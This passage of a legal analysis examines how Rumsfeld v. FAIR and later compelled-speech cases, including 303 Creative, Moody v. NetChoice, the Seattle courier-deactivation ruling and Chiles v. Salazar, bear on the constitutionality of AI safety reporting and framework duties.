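*Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) is the closest of the older cases to FAIR, because it too began with a law about equal treatment. A private veterans' council ran Boston's St Patrick's Day parade. In 1993 it refused to admit a group that wanted to march behind a banner identifying its members as gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish-Americans. Massachusetts barred discrimination in "public accommodations", mostly businesses open to the public. The state's courts decided that the parade was a public accommodation and ordered the council to let the group in.

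Those courts had doubted that the parade was expression at all, because the council admitted almost anyone. Marchers presented patriotic, commercial, political and religious themes, and some of their messages conflicted. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that the First Amendment does not require a speaker to have a narrow, easily summarized message, and that the council qualified for protection by excluding a message it disliked. Every contingent affects what a parade communicates, so the order would have altered the parade's content.

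The Court accepted the Massachusetts statute as applied to hotels and shops. The council already let gay people march with other groups, so in practice the state's order added a message to the parade and did little to open it to people who had been excluded. Volokh notes that the statute was content-neutral, yet the Court applied much tougher scrutiny than neutral laws normally face, because the order changed what the organisers were communicating. A government cannot win under FAIR just by showing that its statute regulates conduct on its face, because officials can apply such a statute in a way that regulates speech, as they did with the parade.

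### Wedding websites

Lorie Smith, a graphic designer in Colorado, wanted to start making wedding websites. She believed marriage was only between a man and a woman, and she feared the state's anti-discrimination law would require her to make sites for same-sex weddings. She sued before offering the service to anyone.

*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) depended heavily on stipulations, facts both sides had agreed on, because there was no actual website for the judges to look at. The Congressional Research Service's *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) sets out the important ones. Smith would work with clients of any sexual orientation but would not create content that contradicted her beliefs. She would customise each site, and each would communicate ideas by celebrating and promoting the couple's "unique love story" and her own view of true marriage.

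Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for six justices, concluded from these facts that the websites were "pure speech" and that the speech was Smith's own, even though she would be telling the couple's story and following their instructions. He distinguished the websites from ordinary products that a shop sells off the shelf to all customers. If Colorado could compel Smith to make such a site, he reasoned, a government could also compel a Muslim director to make a film with a Zionist message.

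The result answered a question that the Court had avoided. In 2018, Volokh found no settled rule on whether the state may compel people to create speech for customers. He argued that it may not, because writing or photographing something demands more of a person's mind than displaying a licence plate does. In his view, making a gay-rights supporter produce a flattering video about military recruiters would be much closer to *Wooley* than to *FAIR*. According to Carpenter's *The Volokh Briefs*, Volokh pressed the argument in six cases over a decade, while many people maintained that anti-discrimination laws for businesses should face no rigorous free speech review.

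Colorado's main defence, which resembled the government's in FAIR, was that Smith had to sell to everyone what she sold to anyone, and that any burden on her speech was incidental. Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepted this in a dissent for three justices. She read FAIR as treating the law schools' e-mails and notices as incidental because the schools had to do for the military only what they already did for other recruiters. She acknowledged that Colorado's law would require Smith's company to create and sell speech, but only speech of a kind it had chosen to offer the public. She said the company could still decide what its sites contained. For example, it could offer only sites with biblical quotations describing marriage as between one man and one woman, provided it sold them to any couple who asked.

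Gorsuch read FAIR more narrowly. He wrote that the only expressive activity required of the law schools was posting logistical notices, such as the one about Room 123. He accepted that governments may sometimes require people to state factual and uncontroversial information, particularly in advertising. But Colorado wanted Smith to express a view of marriage she did not share, and he held that this directly regulated her speech.

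Roberts's opinion supports both readings, since the same passage mentions the comparison with other recruiters and the modest content of the e-mails. The readings lead to different results when the required message is more promotional. Volokh imagines a law school that routinely sends students messages such as "Advance your career by meeting with the recruiters", and a statute that requires it to send the same message for the Army. He would limit FAIR to factual information, so the statute would fail. Under Sotomayor's reasoning it might well survive, because the school would only be treating the Army like other recruiters. The majority's emphasis on logistics puts the law closer to Volokh's position.

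Gorsuch's reading may be the more useful one for AI safety duties, which rarely depend on how a company treats others. If FAIR was decided as it was because the required words were plain and practical, there is at least an argument that it supports a duty to report certain events. The argument is weaker for a risk assessment, which requires a company to say much more than a room number.

*303 Creative* left many questions open. Barak-Corren (2024), in *Cleaning the Mess of 303 Creative v. Elenis*, criticises both opinions and notes that the majority saw "pure speech" where the dissent saw "conduct, not speech". King (2026) attributes much of the uncertainty to the stipulations, which meant the Court did not have to analyse which activities are expressive. Cole, in *We Do No Such Thing*, reads the decision narrowly. He argues that it protects a business's objection to a message but not its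 objection to a customer's identity, and so should have little effect on anti-discrimination law.

The majority also did not name the level of scrutiny it applied. The Congressional Research Service observes that the opinion could mean a state may never use such a law to compel speech, however strong its reasons. Under that reading, a government that failed to show that FAIR covers its law could not then justify the law by the strength of its reasons.

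### Social media feeds

In 2021 Texas barred social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida passed a similar law that covered more companies. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws, and the two federal appeals courts that heard the cases disagreed.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law in 2022, relying on FAIR and *PruneYard*, the shopping-centre case. Judge Andrew Oldham's opinion closely followed Roberts's language about law schools in saying that the platforms "are not 'speaking' when they host other people's speech". He reasoned that they carried nearly everything users posted, and that nobody would mistake a user's opinion for Facebook's. On this view, moderating content was not speech, so Texas could regulate the platforms as it might regulate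 a telephone company. The Eleventh Circuit had blocked most of Florida's law a few months earlier because it regarded a decision to remove or demote a post as an editorial judgement.

The Supreme Court set aside both decisions on 1 July 2024 without deciding whether either law was constitutional. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole instead of its application to a particular service. It therefore had to show that a substantial number of each law's applications were unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. But nobody had worked out what the laws covered. The parties had argued about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and the justices also wanted to know about direct messages, Gmail's filtering, reviews on Etsy and payments on Venmo. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts to determine what the laws covered.

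Justice Kagan nevertheless explained how the Fifth Circuit had misread the precedents, so that the lower court would not repeat the mistake. A feed shows each user a tiny fraction of billions of posts. Software picks most of them by predicting what the user will like, but it also applies the platform's written standards on which messages to demote, label or remove. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of what it classed as hate speech. The Texas law would have stopped it from disfavouring posts because they supported Nazi ideology or recommended phony treatments for diseases. Kagan reasoned that users write the individual posts but the platform creates the compilation, much as a newspaper creates an opinion page from other people's articles. Under *Hurley*, it did not matter that the platforms accepted most posts.

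FAIR and *PruneYard* did not help Texas, because neither the law schools' recruiting service nor the shopping centre was engaged in expression. Kagan added in a footnote that an organisation may be expressive in one function and not in another. The Court could not have decided FAIR on that ground, she wrote, if the statute had affected what happened in law school classes. The footnote implies that an AI developer cannot refuse every inspection because some of its work is expressive. It also implies that the government cannot treat everything the developer does as conduct merely because running a data centre is conduct.

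The justices divided over how much of this to decide. Five justices, including Kagan, supported her whole opinion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the review of the precedents, including the account of FAIR, but not its application to the feeds. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, agreed only that the facial challenges had failed and called everything else "nonbinding dicta". He has a point, since the Court did not need to discuss the feeds to send the cases back. But a lower court would be taking a risk if it ignored five justices who had told the Fifth Circuit where it went wrong. Reid observes in *NetChoice's First Amendment Litigation Adventures Approved for a Second Season* that no justice went nearly as far as the Fifth Circuit had.

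### Justice Barrett on curation by AI

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but doubted that its reasoning would cover every kind of software. Suppose people at a platform decide to remove posts supporting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find and delete them. Barrett thought the First Amendment would protect that choice even if no person reviewed the individual deletions, because the algorithm would be carrying out a human decision about what to exclude.

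Barrett was less sure about an algorithm that just shows each user more of what the user already likes. Kagan had set such feeds aside in a footnote, since Facebook and YouTube also applied standards of their own. Barrett then described a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a large language model to decide what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice in that case.

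Barrett did not answer, and no other justice joined her opinion. She wrote that technology may weaken the connection between a moderation decision and a person's right to decide which ideas deserve expression, and that this might matter constitutionally. She also wondered whether foreign control of a platform would affect its rights. She advised companies to challenge a law as it applies to one function, so that a court can examine how that function works.

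Justice Barrett's questions in Moody were about using AI to curate other people's posts, not about whether a model's own output is its developer's expression. But they suggest that a developer will have to show more than that its product generates words, and may have to show which human choices the law affects.

### What takes a duty outside FAIR

A company that wants to rely on these cases needs some expression of its own. The Court has clearly recognised newspapers, company newsletters, parades and customised websites, and after *Moody* a feed curated under the platform's standards very probably qualifies too. Collections of other people's material are harder cases. Volokh calls a protected collection a "coherent speech product" and suggests looking for a custom of choosing speakers by what they say. Newspapers have such a custom, but shopping centres don't, and in his view neither does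 a law school that lets almost any employer book a room.

Alito proposed a stricter test in *Moody*, under which a compiler must show that it uses editorial discretion to select and present the material, that the result makes "some sort of collective point", and that the forced addition would affect its message. An anthology of English poetry would pass, because the editors' choices express a view about which poems deserve attention, but a neighbourhood directory that lists everyone who asks would not. Six justices joined the part of Kagan's opinion that reaffirms *Hurley*'s rejection of a narrow-message requirement, so a developer does not have to reduce its expression to a single, specific message. It remains unclear how much selection is enough.

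The boundary can also move. In 2018, Volokh placed cable television on the unprotected side because the Court had described its channels as unrelated segments that viewers choose individually, but Kagan later treated a cable operator's choice of channels as expression. As Volokh reads *NIFLA*, the pregnancy-centre case, the Court treated everything a client learned from a centre as a single body of speech, so even a separate notice in the waiting room altered it. He finds this plausible because people visit such centres for information and advice. A government should still be wary of the precedent, since it lets a challenger argue that a stand-alone notice changes the rest of what a company tells its customers.

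The company must next show that the law interferes with that expression. The clearest interference is making a speaker insert something into its own product, which is generally unconstitutional even when the insertion is factual. Volokh thinks that duties to disclose facts in a separate document may well be largely permissible, but he noted that the Supreme Court had not said so and that lower courts were split. Requiring a developer to add a warning to its model's answers would change the product itself, while requiring it to file a form with an agency would not.

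The justices disagree about whether forced speech interferes with a host's message only if the audience mistakes that speech for the host's own. Kagan wrote that the Court had never made a compiler's protection depend on that risk. No one would have thought that the *Miami Herald* endorsed a candidate's reply to the paper's attack on him. Alito argued that the risk had mattered a great deal outside the core cases, such as books and newspapers. He read FAIR as accepting that turning recruiters away expressed a message, and as ruling against the schools because students would not attribute the recruiters' views to them. His reading is hard to reconcile with Roberts's holding in FAIR that excluding recruiters was not inherently expressive. Kagan's account, in which the schools were not speaking when they hosted interviews, fits the opinion better.

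Volokh does not think the Court has resolved a further difficulty in hosting cases. New Hampshire used the Maynards' car to display its motto, and Congress used law schools' rooms to deliver the Army's message, yet only the Maynards won. His best explanation, of which he is sceptical, is that the law schools were hosting a speaker rather than displaying the message themselves. He concludes that the government may make owners host speakers when it selects them without regard to content, or when the speaker is the government itself, but may not favour particular private speakers. If he is right, a law that gave a named advocacy group space on a developer's website would be vulnerable to challenge, whereas a right of entry for government officials would be closer to the law upheld in FAIR.

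A law that interferes with a speaker's message must pass First Amendment review, but it can survive. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, cable operators objected to a federal rule that they carry local broadcast stations. The Court agreed that the rule interfered with their editorial discretion, but upheld it in 1997 because Congress wanted to preserve local broadcasting for households without cable. Texas, by contrast, wanted to change the balance of opinions on the platforms, and Kagan held that this interest failed even intermediate review. A safety statute would have a stronger claim to serve an interest unrelated to anyone's views, provided its sponsors do not say they passed it to correct what AI companies tell the public.

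Some laws compel a company's own words and involve no hosting. The question for these laws is whether the words are more than logistics. Volokh's example of logistical speech is an innkeeper who must accept all guests and therefore tell them their room numbers.

The Texas and Florida statutes also required platforms to explain why they took down a user's post, and Florida required a "thorough rationale" within seven days. These provisions received much less attention than the rules on removing posts. The explanation would be factual, and the company could write it in its own words, but it would also be an account of an editorial decision. The Eleventh Circuit thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be unduly burdensome and would discourage platforms from making them. The Fifth Circuit replied that the platforms already had a complaints process and only needed to enlarge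 it.

The Supreme Court left that dispute to the lower courts, but told them to keep in mind that the platforms engage in expression when they moderate their main feeds. A duty to explain a decision is therefore harder to defend when the decision is itself expressive. Safety laws often require developers to explain how they test a model and why they consider it fit for release, and these duties would also be harder to defend if courts treated those decisions as expression.

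## How appeals courts apply FAIR to business regulation

A company is not usually expressing anything when it sets a price, asks a customer for identification, stops using a contractor or makes most other business decisions. Laws about such decisions tend to require some paperwork, which companies have increasingly challenged as compelled speech. Courts have often responded by applying FAIR, although that case was about military recruiters on campus.

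In the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) paper *Against Rumsfeld Deference* (2026), WLF lawyer Zac Morgan objects to this trend. He lists seven decisions that use FAIR, on subjects including drug prices, vitamin supplements and food delivery. The Supreme Court has set aside two of them, including the Fifth Circuit's ruling on the Texas platform law. Of the others, the Ninth Circuit's ruling on delivery couriers is probably the most useful for AI safety duties, because it concerned a policy that companies had to write down.

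### Seattle's rules on dropping couriers

Couriers for Uber and Instacart get work through an account on the company's app, and the company can end the relationship by closing, or "deactivating", the account. Seattle thought the companies were leaving too many of these decisions to algorithms, and that the customer ratings behind those decisions were very likely to reflect racial bias. In 2023 it passed the App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, which covers delivery couriers and personal shoppers but not rideshare drivers.

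The ordinance forbids "unwarranted" deactivations of workers' accounts. A company must first give workers a written deactivation policy detailed enough for them to see what counts as a violation and how to avoid one. The policy must be "reasonably related" to the company's "safe and efficient operations". The ordinance gives eight examples of rules that are not, including deactivating workers for turning down offers of work, for talking to the media about their pay, or solely because of their average customer rating. Before deactivating anyone, the company must also investigate and show that the worker probably broke the policy, although it can act immediately in cases of egregious misconduct.

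Uber and Instacart challenged the duty to give workers a written deactivation policy and the standard for what that policy may contain, but not the ban on unwarranted deactivations itself. They asked for a preliminary injunction to block the challenged provisions during the case, and District Judge Marsha Pechman refused. On 4 March 2026, in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle*, two of the three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with her on the speech claim.

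Judge Richard Clifton, writing for himself and Judge Susan Graber, found that the conduct triggering the penalty was the unwarranted closing of accounts, a business dealing with no significant expressive element. He concluded that the ordinance's inevitable effect and stated purpose both concerned keeping couriers informed and employed while protecting the public. The companies wanted him to look only at the two provisions they had challenged, but he replied that reading those provisions alone would "orphan them from their purpose".

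He accepted that the ordinance compels a written communication and dictates some of its content, but he held that this burden on speech was incidental. He compared it to Chief Justice Roberts's example in FAIR of an employer who must take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. Laws on discrimination and workplace safety, he wrote, routinely require companies to bring their internal policies up to a minimum standard and tell workers what those policies are.

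Seattle helped its case by keeping the duty narrow. A company must give the policy to its own workers but does not have to publish it. It may tell them that the city required the policy and add its objections in the same message. Clifton treated these features as further signs that the city wanted to regulate deactivations and had little interest in making companies speak.

The ruling extends FAIR beyond its facts. A delivery company in Seattle must give its couriers a written policy no matter how it treats anyone else, whereas the law schools' duty depended on how they treated other employers. Clifton did not discuss this difference, but his ruling makes sense only if FAIR covers ordinary duties that apply to a whole industry.

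Clifton also resolved in the government's favour a question FAIR leaves open: what test incidental speech must pass. Under his approach, once a court finds that a law is directed at non-expressive conduct, its analysis is essentially complete. Seattle did not have to prove that written policies reduce unfair deactivations, or that a less demanding rule would have failed.

### The dissent

Judge Mark Bennett thought the ordinance regulated both conduct and speech. In his view, the ban on unwarranted deactivations regulated conduct, but drafting a policy and giving it to workers was speech. He cited Supreme Court decisions that treat creating and disclosing information as speech. He argued that a city cannot protect a speech requirement from review by putting it in the same law as a conduct requirement.

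The ordinance's timetable gave Bennett good evidence that the two duties were separate. Seattle's labour office could fine companies over their written policies from January 2025, but not for unwarranted deactivations until June 2027. For those 29 months, the office could fine companies for what he regarded as the speech violation, but not for breaking the conduct rule that the speech was supposed to support.

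Clifton answered that the ban had force from the start because workers could already sue over any violation. He thought the delay showed only that the city cared more about compliance than punishment. The city's own figures give him some support, as they show the ordinance was already changing what companies did with accounts, even without those fines. In *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards reports that since January 2025 its staff have helped more than 30 workers get their accounts back and have made companies redo the deactivation process in more than 20 instances.

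Bennett also pointed to the ordinance's finding that couriers often do not know how companies will evaluate them, which he took as evidence that disclosure was one of the city's aims. He is probably right, but it may not matter much, because disclosure also helps prevent the deactivations that the city wanted to reduce. Couriers can't avoid breaking rules they haven't been shown.

Bennett's most ambitious argument was that the ordinance contains no independent rule about conduct. It defines an unwarranted deactivation as one that does not comply with the section on deactivation policies, and Bennett read that section as limiting only what a policy may say. On his reading, a company may deactivate a courier for a reason unrelated to safety or efficiency, but it may not "speak a policy" of that kind or depart from the policy it has.

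That reading is too literal. The same section requires a company to show that the worker broke its policy. So, apart from exceptions such as egregious misconduct, a company can't drop a courier for a reason its policy doesn't list, and the policy can't list unreasonable reasons. The written policy determines who keeps an account, whereas New Hampshire's motto had no comparable effect on how anyone drove.

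### The fallback argument and the state of the case

The majority added that Seattle would win even if the ordinance did regulate speech. All three judges agreed that any such speech would be commercial and that *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual disclosures, would apply to the policy requirement. They disagreed about whether a deactivation policy is "purely factual and uncontroversial". Clifton reasoned that once a company adopts a policy, a notice describing it is literally true, and that a single web page would satisfy the duty. Bennett replied that any published statement creates a fact about what it says. A company that writes a deactivation policy must balance safety against efficiency and profit, and in his view the ordinance made it publish its opinion on how to balance them. He would have sent the case back to Pechman to apply the correct test, without declaring the ordinance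 invalid.

Bennett's objection would apply at least as strongly to an AI safety framework, in which a developer has to judge which risks are severe enough to act on.

Clifton also distinguished two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions, *X Corp. v. Bonta* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the court applied strict scrutiny to California laws that made internet companies report to the state on harmful content. He wrote that those reports called for opinions on highly controversial issues and went to an outside party, the government, while couriers were receiving internal communications about the terms of their own work. A state defending AI incident reports can rely on his treatment of FAIR, but it will also have to address this distinction, because incident reports go to a government agency.

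Uber and Instacart asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its March decision, and Seattle opposed the request in June (Morse, 2026, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*). The request appears to have still been pending in mid-August, when the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had supported the companies in court, showed no ruling. On 5 August, the Second Circuit cited the March decision as authority in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (2026). Even if the March decision stands, it settles only that the companies were unlikely to win. The parties had agreed to a stay until the appeals ended.

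A government that wins under FAIR can still lose on other grounds. New York City passed its own law requiring notice before a company drops a driver, and a federal judge blocked it in July 2026, days before it was due to take effect. According to Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* (2026), the judge thought the law would severely impair the companies' contracts without serving a broad enough public interest.

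### An agreement that calls a price "fair"

*Janssen Pharmaceuticals v. Kennedy* (2025) applied FAIR to wording chosen by Congress, whereas the companies in the Seattle case had chosen the words of their own policies. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans, set the prices it pays for some expensive drugs. A manufacturer signs an agreement to negotiate and then another that records the "maximum fair price". If it refuses, it faces a steep tax unless it withdraws its products from Medicare and Medicaid. Janssen objected that the agreements made it endorse a price it considered unfair.

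The case went to the Third Circuit, which had ruled for the law schools in 2004 and been reversed. This time it sided with the government, saying it had "no trouble concluding that the Program is directed at conduct" (quoted by WLF). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026, which left the ruling in place but does not mean the justices agreed with it.

Signing a contract is a strong example of speech that carries out conduct. The signature commits the manufacturer to sell at a certain price, and the agreement would be hard to enforce without it. In *FAIR*, Roberts relied on *Giboney*, the case about ice wholesalers, for much the same idea.

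The word "fair" is harder to justify this way. Congress could have called the figure a "maximum price", and Medicare would have paid exactly the same amount. In that respect, the word resembles the motto on a New Hampshire licence plate, which, unlike the number, isn't needed to identify the car. Morgan describes the law as making drug companies "attest" that the price is fair, but this overstates what they sign. The government's standard agreement says that statutory terms such as "maximum fair price" carry only their statutory meaning and do not reflect the parties' views. Without that clause, Janssen's argument would have been considerably stronger. Manufacturers also remain free to criticize the price publicly.

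A legislature that gives a required form a flattering or damning label takes a risk for no regulatory gain. An AI safety law that required a developer to certify its model as "safe" would invite the objection Janssen raised. Requiring the developer to certify that it had run certain tests would largely avoid that objection.

### Age checks, tips and customer data

New York bars shops from selling weight-loss and muscle-building supplements to people under 18. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, an industry group, argued that the law restricted speech because its coverage depends on how sellers market a product. It also argued that the law compelled speech because sellers must tell customers that the product is age-restricted and check their identification.

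In *Council for Responsible Nutrition v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit assumed, without deciding, that the sales ban regulated speech because of its content (Holland & Knight, 2026), and upheld it under *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test for commercial speech. The court found enough evidence that the ban would protect minors' health, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit rejects industry challenge to dietary supplements for minors law*. On the compelled speech claim, the court instead relied on FAIR and *PruneYard*, according to a commentary on Casemine, and distinguished *Hurley* because an age check does not alter the seller's own message.

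The age check is a very easy case under FAIR. A cashier who asks for identification is enforcing the age limit, and nobody would take the request for an opinion about supplements. The industry group nonetheless petitioned the Supreme Court for review on 30 March, according to the Court's docket in *Council For Responsible Nutrition v. Letitia James* (2026).

Rules on tipping are a less clear-cut case. After New York City introduced minimum pay for delivery workers in December 2023, DoorDash and Uber moved the option to tip to a screen that appeared after checkout, and tips fell sharply. The city responded with a law requiring them to offer the option before the customer orders and to suggest a tip of at least 10 per cent. The companies sued, saying that the law made them convey the city's views on tipping.

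Judge George Daniels refused to block the law on 23 January 2026. He cited FAIR, but the reasoning quoted in SDNY Blog's *Judge Daniels refuses to preliminarily enjoin city law requiring online food orders* rests on commercial speech. The prompt appears only during checkout, and Daniels called it "inseparable from completing the transaction". He thought the law would probably advance the city's aims. CP24's *US federal judges reject DoorDash, Uber, Instacart bids to block New York* (2026) reports that these included clearer costs at checkout and protection for couriers.

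FAIR fits this law's requirement to offer a tip option better than its requirement to suggest a percentage. Customers can't tip at checkout unless the app lets them, so the tip option is part of the service that the city regulates. They don't need a suggested percentage to tip, and that figure is there to influence how much they give. The Second Circuit declined to block the law during the appeal, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Denies Injunction In DoorDash, Uber Tipping Law Dispute With NYC* (2026). Mealey's *Dismissal Mostly Granted In DoorDash, Uber And New York City Tipping Law* (2026) reports that in August a judge dismissed all the companies' claims except the one about compelled speech.

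The same companies won outright against another New York City law, which required them to give customers' names, phone numbers, e-mail and delivery addresses, and orders to any restaurant that asked. Restaurants wanted the data to market to those customers directly. District Judge Analisa Torres struck the law down, writing that regulating speech was "the object—not an incidental byproduct" of the law (quoted in SDNY Blog's *Judge Torres city law compelling food delivery platforms to share customer data*).

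The city did not contest that conclusion on appeal, so the Second Circuit did not need to consider FAIR. It held that *Zauderer* did not apply either, because the data was about customers, not the delivery service. It gave the grounds on which a platform may deactivate a restaurant's account as an example of information that would be about a service, citing the Seattle case. It then held that the law failed *Central Hudson* review.

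The customer data was factual, and the companies already had it on file. A duty to disclose facts can therefore fail if the law regulates nothing except the disclosure. Seattle could tie its notices to a rule about closing accounts, but New York City had no rule about deliveries or prices that the data helped carry out.

### Is FAIR a wartime case?

Morgan argues that governments should not be able to use FAIR in any of these disputes, because the decision is about Congress's power to raise armies and has no place in commerce. When Congress required equal access for recruiters in 2004, the country was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq with a volunteer force and badly needed recruits. Morgan reasons that if Congress can draft a student and send him abroad to kill, it can surely make a college official send an e-mail. He concludes that the Court discussed the First Amendment without seriously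 applying it, and that a judge who cites FAIR in a case about a warning label gives the government an advantage that belongs only to the military.

He compares this to property law. The government did not have to compensate rebels for property it confiscated in the Civil War, but it must compensate raisin growers when it takes their crop.

WLF litigates on the side of business, which may affect its account of the law. The Second Circuit lists Morgan as a lawyer on WLF's brief against the customer-data law, and WLF (2026) claimed the ruling as a victory in a press release. The argument still deserves an answer, because FAIR does stress deference to Congress on military matters.

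But Roberts did not rely on that deference when he found the e-mails incidental, and the example Clifton borrowed from him, the employer's sign, is civilian. A court that wanted to avoid FAIR could come close to the same result by citing *Giboney*, a commercial case from 1949.

The argument from the military draft would also justify too much. If the power to conscript included the power to impose anything less burdensome, Congress could have made law schools praise the war. But Roberts stressed that the schools did not have to endorse anything.

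The Supreme Court's later decisions are also difficult for Morgan. Colorado relied on FAIR in *303 Creative* and Texas relied on it in *Moody*, though neither case involved the military. If the military setting had decided FAIR, the justices could have briefly distinguished it on that ground. Instead, Justice Gorsuch and Justice Kagan both treated FAIR as a decision about speech and distinguished it on that basis.

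Morgan's argument about evidence is stronger. The Court was willing to uphold the Solomon Amendment without data partly because the case involved the military, and a city that regulates delivery apps is not entitled to the same deference. Morgan's complaint that citing FAIR relieves the government of tailoring its laws also accurately describes Clifton's main holding, though not the supplements case, where the judges reviewed the evidence for the sales ban. But Clifton reached his holding by classifying the ordinance as a regulation of conduct, not by deferring to Seattle as Roberts had deferred to Congress. A company that wants to resist FAIR will therefore usually do better to attack that classification, as Bennett did.

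### When a written policy is incidental

Before the Seattle case, a challenger could plausibly argue that FAIR covered only short practical messages, such as the notice about Room 123. A deactivation policy is much longer, and writing one requires judgement. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless treated it as incidental because it served a rule about when companies may close accounts. A document's length and the effort of writing it therefore do not take it outside FAIR, at least in the nine western states the Ninth Circuit covers, including California.

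There must be an actual rule about conduct, however, and the policy must help carry it out. Seattle limited the reasons for which a company could deactivate a courier's account, and the written policy told couriers what those reasons were. If the city had let companies close accounts for any reason and only required them to publish their reasons, Clifton could hardly have said that the ordinance was aimed at deactivations. It would have looked more like the customer-data law.

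California's frontier AI law falls somewhere between the two. A large developer must follow the safety framework it writes, so the framework governs its conduct, as a deactivation policy does. But the developer largely decides what the framework commits it to, and it must publish the framework instead of giving it to the people whose work depends on it.

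## Chiles v. Salazar and the limits of incidental speech

The Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* on 31 March 2026, 27 days after the Ninth Circuit sided with Seattle over its rules on dropping couriers. Colorado had defended its ban on conversion therapy much as Seattle defended its ordinance, by arguing that the law targeted conduct and burdened speech only incidentally. The justices rejected that defence 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion also restated when speech counts as incident to conduct, and governments that rely on FAIR now have to address that restatement.

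### A ban applied to talk

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado. Some of her clients, including teenagers, are content with their sexual orientation or gender identity, while others hope to change their attractions or behaviour. She only talks to her clients, and does not prescribe medicines or use physical techniques.

In 2019 Colorado barred licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors. The law defined the therapy as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, so the ban covered conversation as well as electric shocks. Counsellors who broke the law risked a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. The statute expressly allowed them to offer acceptance and support, and to assist a client undergoing gender transition.

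Chiles challenged the law only as it applied to talk therapy and did not dispute that the state could ban physical techniques. The district court and the Tenth Circuit nonetheless held that the law mainly regulated which treatments a licensed professional may provide. They classified it as a regulation of professional conduct, applied rational-basis review and refused to block it. The Ninth Circuit had upheld a similar Washington State law on much the same reasoning, while the Eleventh Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion.

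Gorsuch considered the law as applied to Chiles. Because she only speaks with her clients, he reasoned, the law regulated what she could say, and calling her words a "treatment" did not change that. He also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because she could help a gay teenager accept his orientation but could not help one who wanted to change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply more demanding review and left the ban on physical techniques in place.

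### The two questions

Gorsuch relied on two earlier cases in which a law that usually governs conduct was applied to someone who was only speaking. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the state prosecuted Paul Cohen for disturbing the peace, an offense people often commit by brawling. Cohen had only worn a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse corridor. The Court held that California could not punish him for the message.

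*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned the federal ban on giving "material support" to foreign terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach some of these groups how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. The government argued that the ban regulated conduct. The Court agreed that it often did, but held that, as applied to the plaintiffs, it regulated speech based on its content. The Court still upheld the ban on national security grounds, so a law can survive even when a court rejects the argument that it regulates only conduct.

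From these decisions Gorsuch concluded that it does not matter whether a law mostly addresses conduct and only sometimes catches speech. In his account, the cases on speech incident to conduct ask two different questions, on page 649 of the opinion:

1. Does the law restrict speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct?
2. Does the law restrict expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content?

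His example of the first is speech promoting the sale of contraband. A dealer who offers illegal goods is using words to carry out a crime, so the state may punish the offer. Here he cited *Giboney*, the ice-wholesaler case that Roberts had relied on for part of FAIR. His example of the second is an ordinance against outdoor fires, which would stop a protester from burning a flag in the street just as it would stop a neighbour from burning leaves.

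Colorado's law failed both tests. Chiles's advice was not a step towards anything unlawful, because her clients were free to try to change their attractions or behaviour, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give them the same advice. The law also regulated speech based on its content, since it allowed one kind of counselling about sexuality and forbade the opposite kind.

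### Professional speech and informed consent

Colorado also pointed out that its law applied only to licensed professionals. The Court had largely rejected that argument in *NIFLA*, the pregnancy-centre case. California had defended its compulsory notice as a regulation of "professional speech", and the Court refused to recognise any such category.

*NIFLA* accepted that two kinds of law affecting professionals can avoid strict scrutiny, though neither depends on whether the speaker is licensed. One kind requires factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, as in *Zauderer*. The other regulates conduct and burdens speech incidentally. The Court's main example of the second was a Pennsylvania law, upheld in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), that required doctors to give patients certain information before an abortion. California's notice, by contrast, was not tied to any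 procedure. A centre had to give it to every client, whether or not she wanted medical treatment.

In *Chiles*, Colorado compared its ban to informed-consent laws like Pennsylvania's. Gorsuch replied that those laws regulate speech only as incidental to separate physical conduct that would be an assault without the patient's consent. They also usually require only factual and uncontroversial information. As applied to Chiles, Colorado's law regulated no separate conduct to which her speech could be incidental.

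A court can learn more about FAIR from this passage than from the contraband and bonfire examples. Informed-consent laws compel speech, and Gorsuch accepted that they can be valid because of the conduct they accompany.

Gorsuch was less receptive to Colorado's attempt to combine several traditions. The state argued that medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice suits together showed that states may forbid substandard care even when a professional provides it through speech. He held that separate traditions cannot be combined into a new, broader exception. A state would probably fail for the same reason if it argued that product warnings, accident reports and financial disclosures together justify an exemption for speech about AI risks. It would have to show that its law fits one of those traditions taken alone.

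### Would the recruiter e-mails pass?

Neither the majority nor the concurrence in *Chiles* cited *FAIR*. The dissent cited it once, on page 680, for the principle that speakers may choose the content of their own message, which *FAIR* had taken from *Hurley*. So no justice explained how the law schools' e-mails fit the new formulation.

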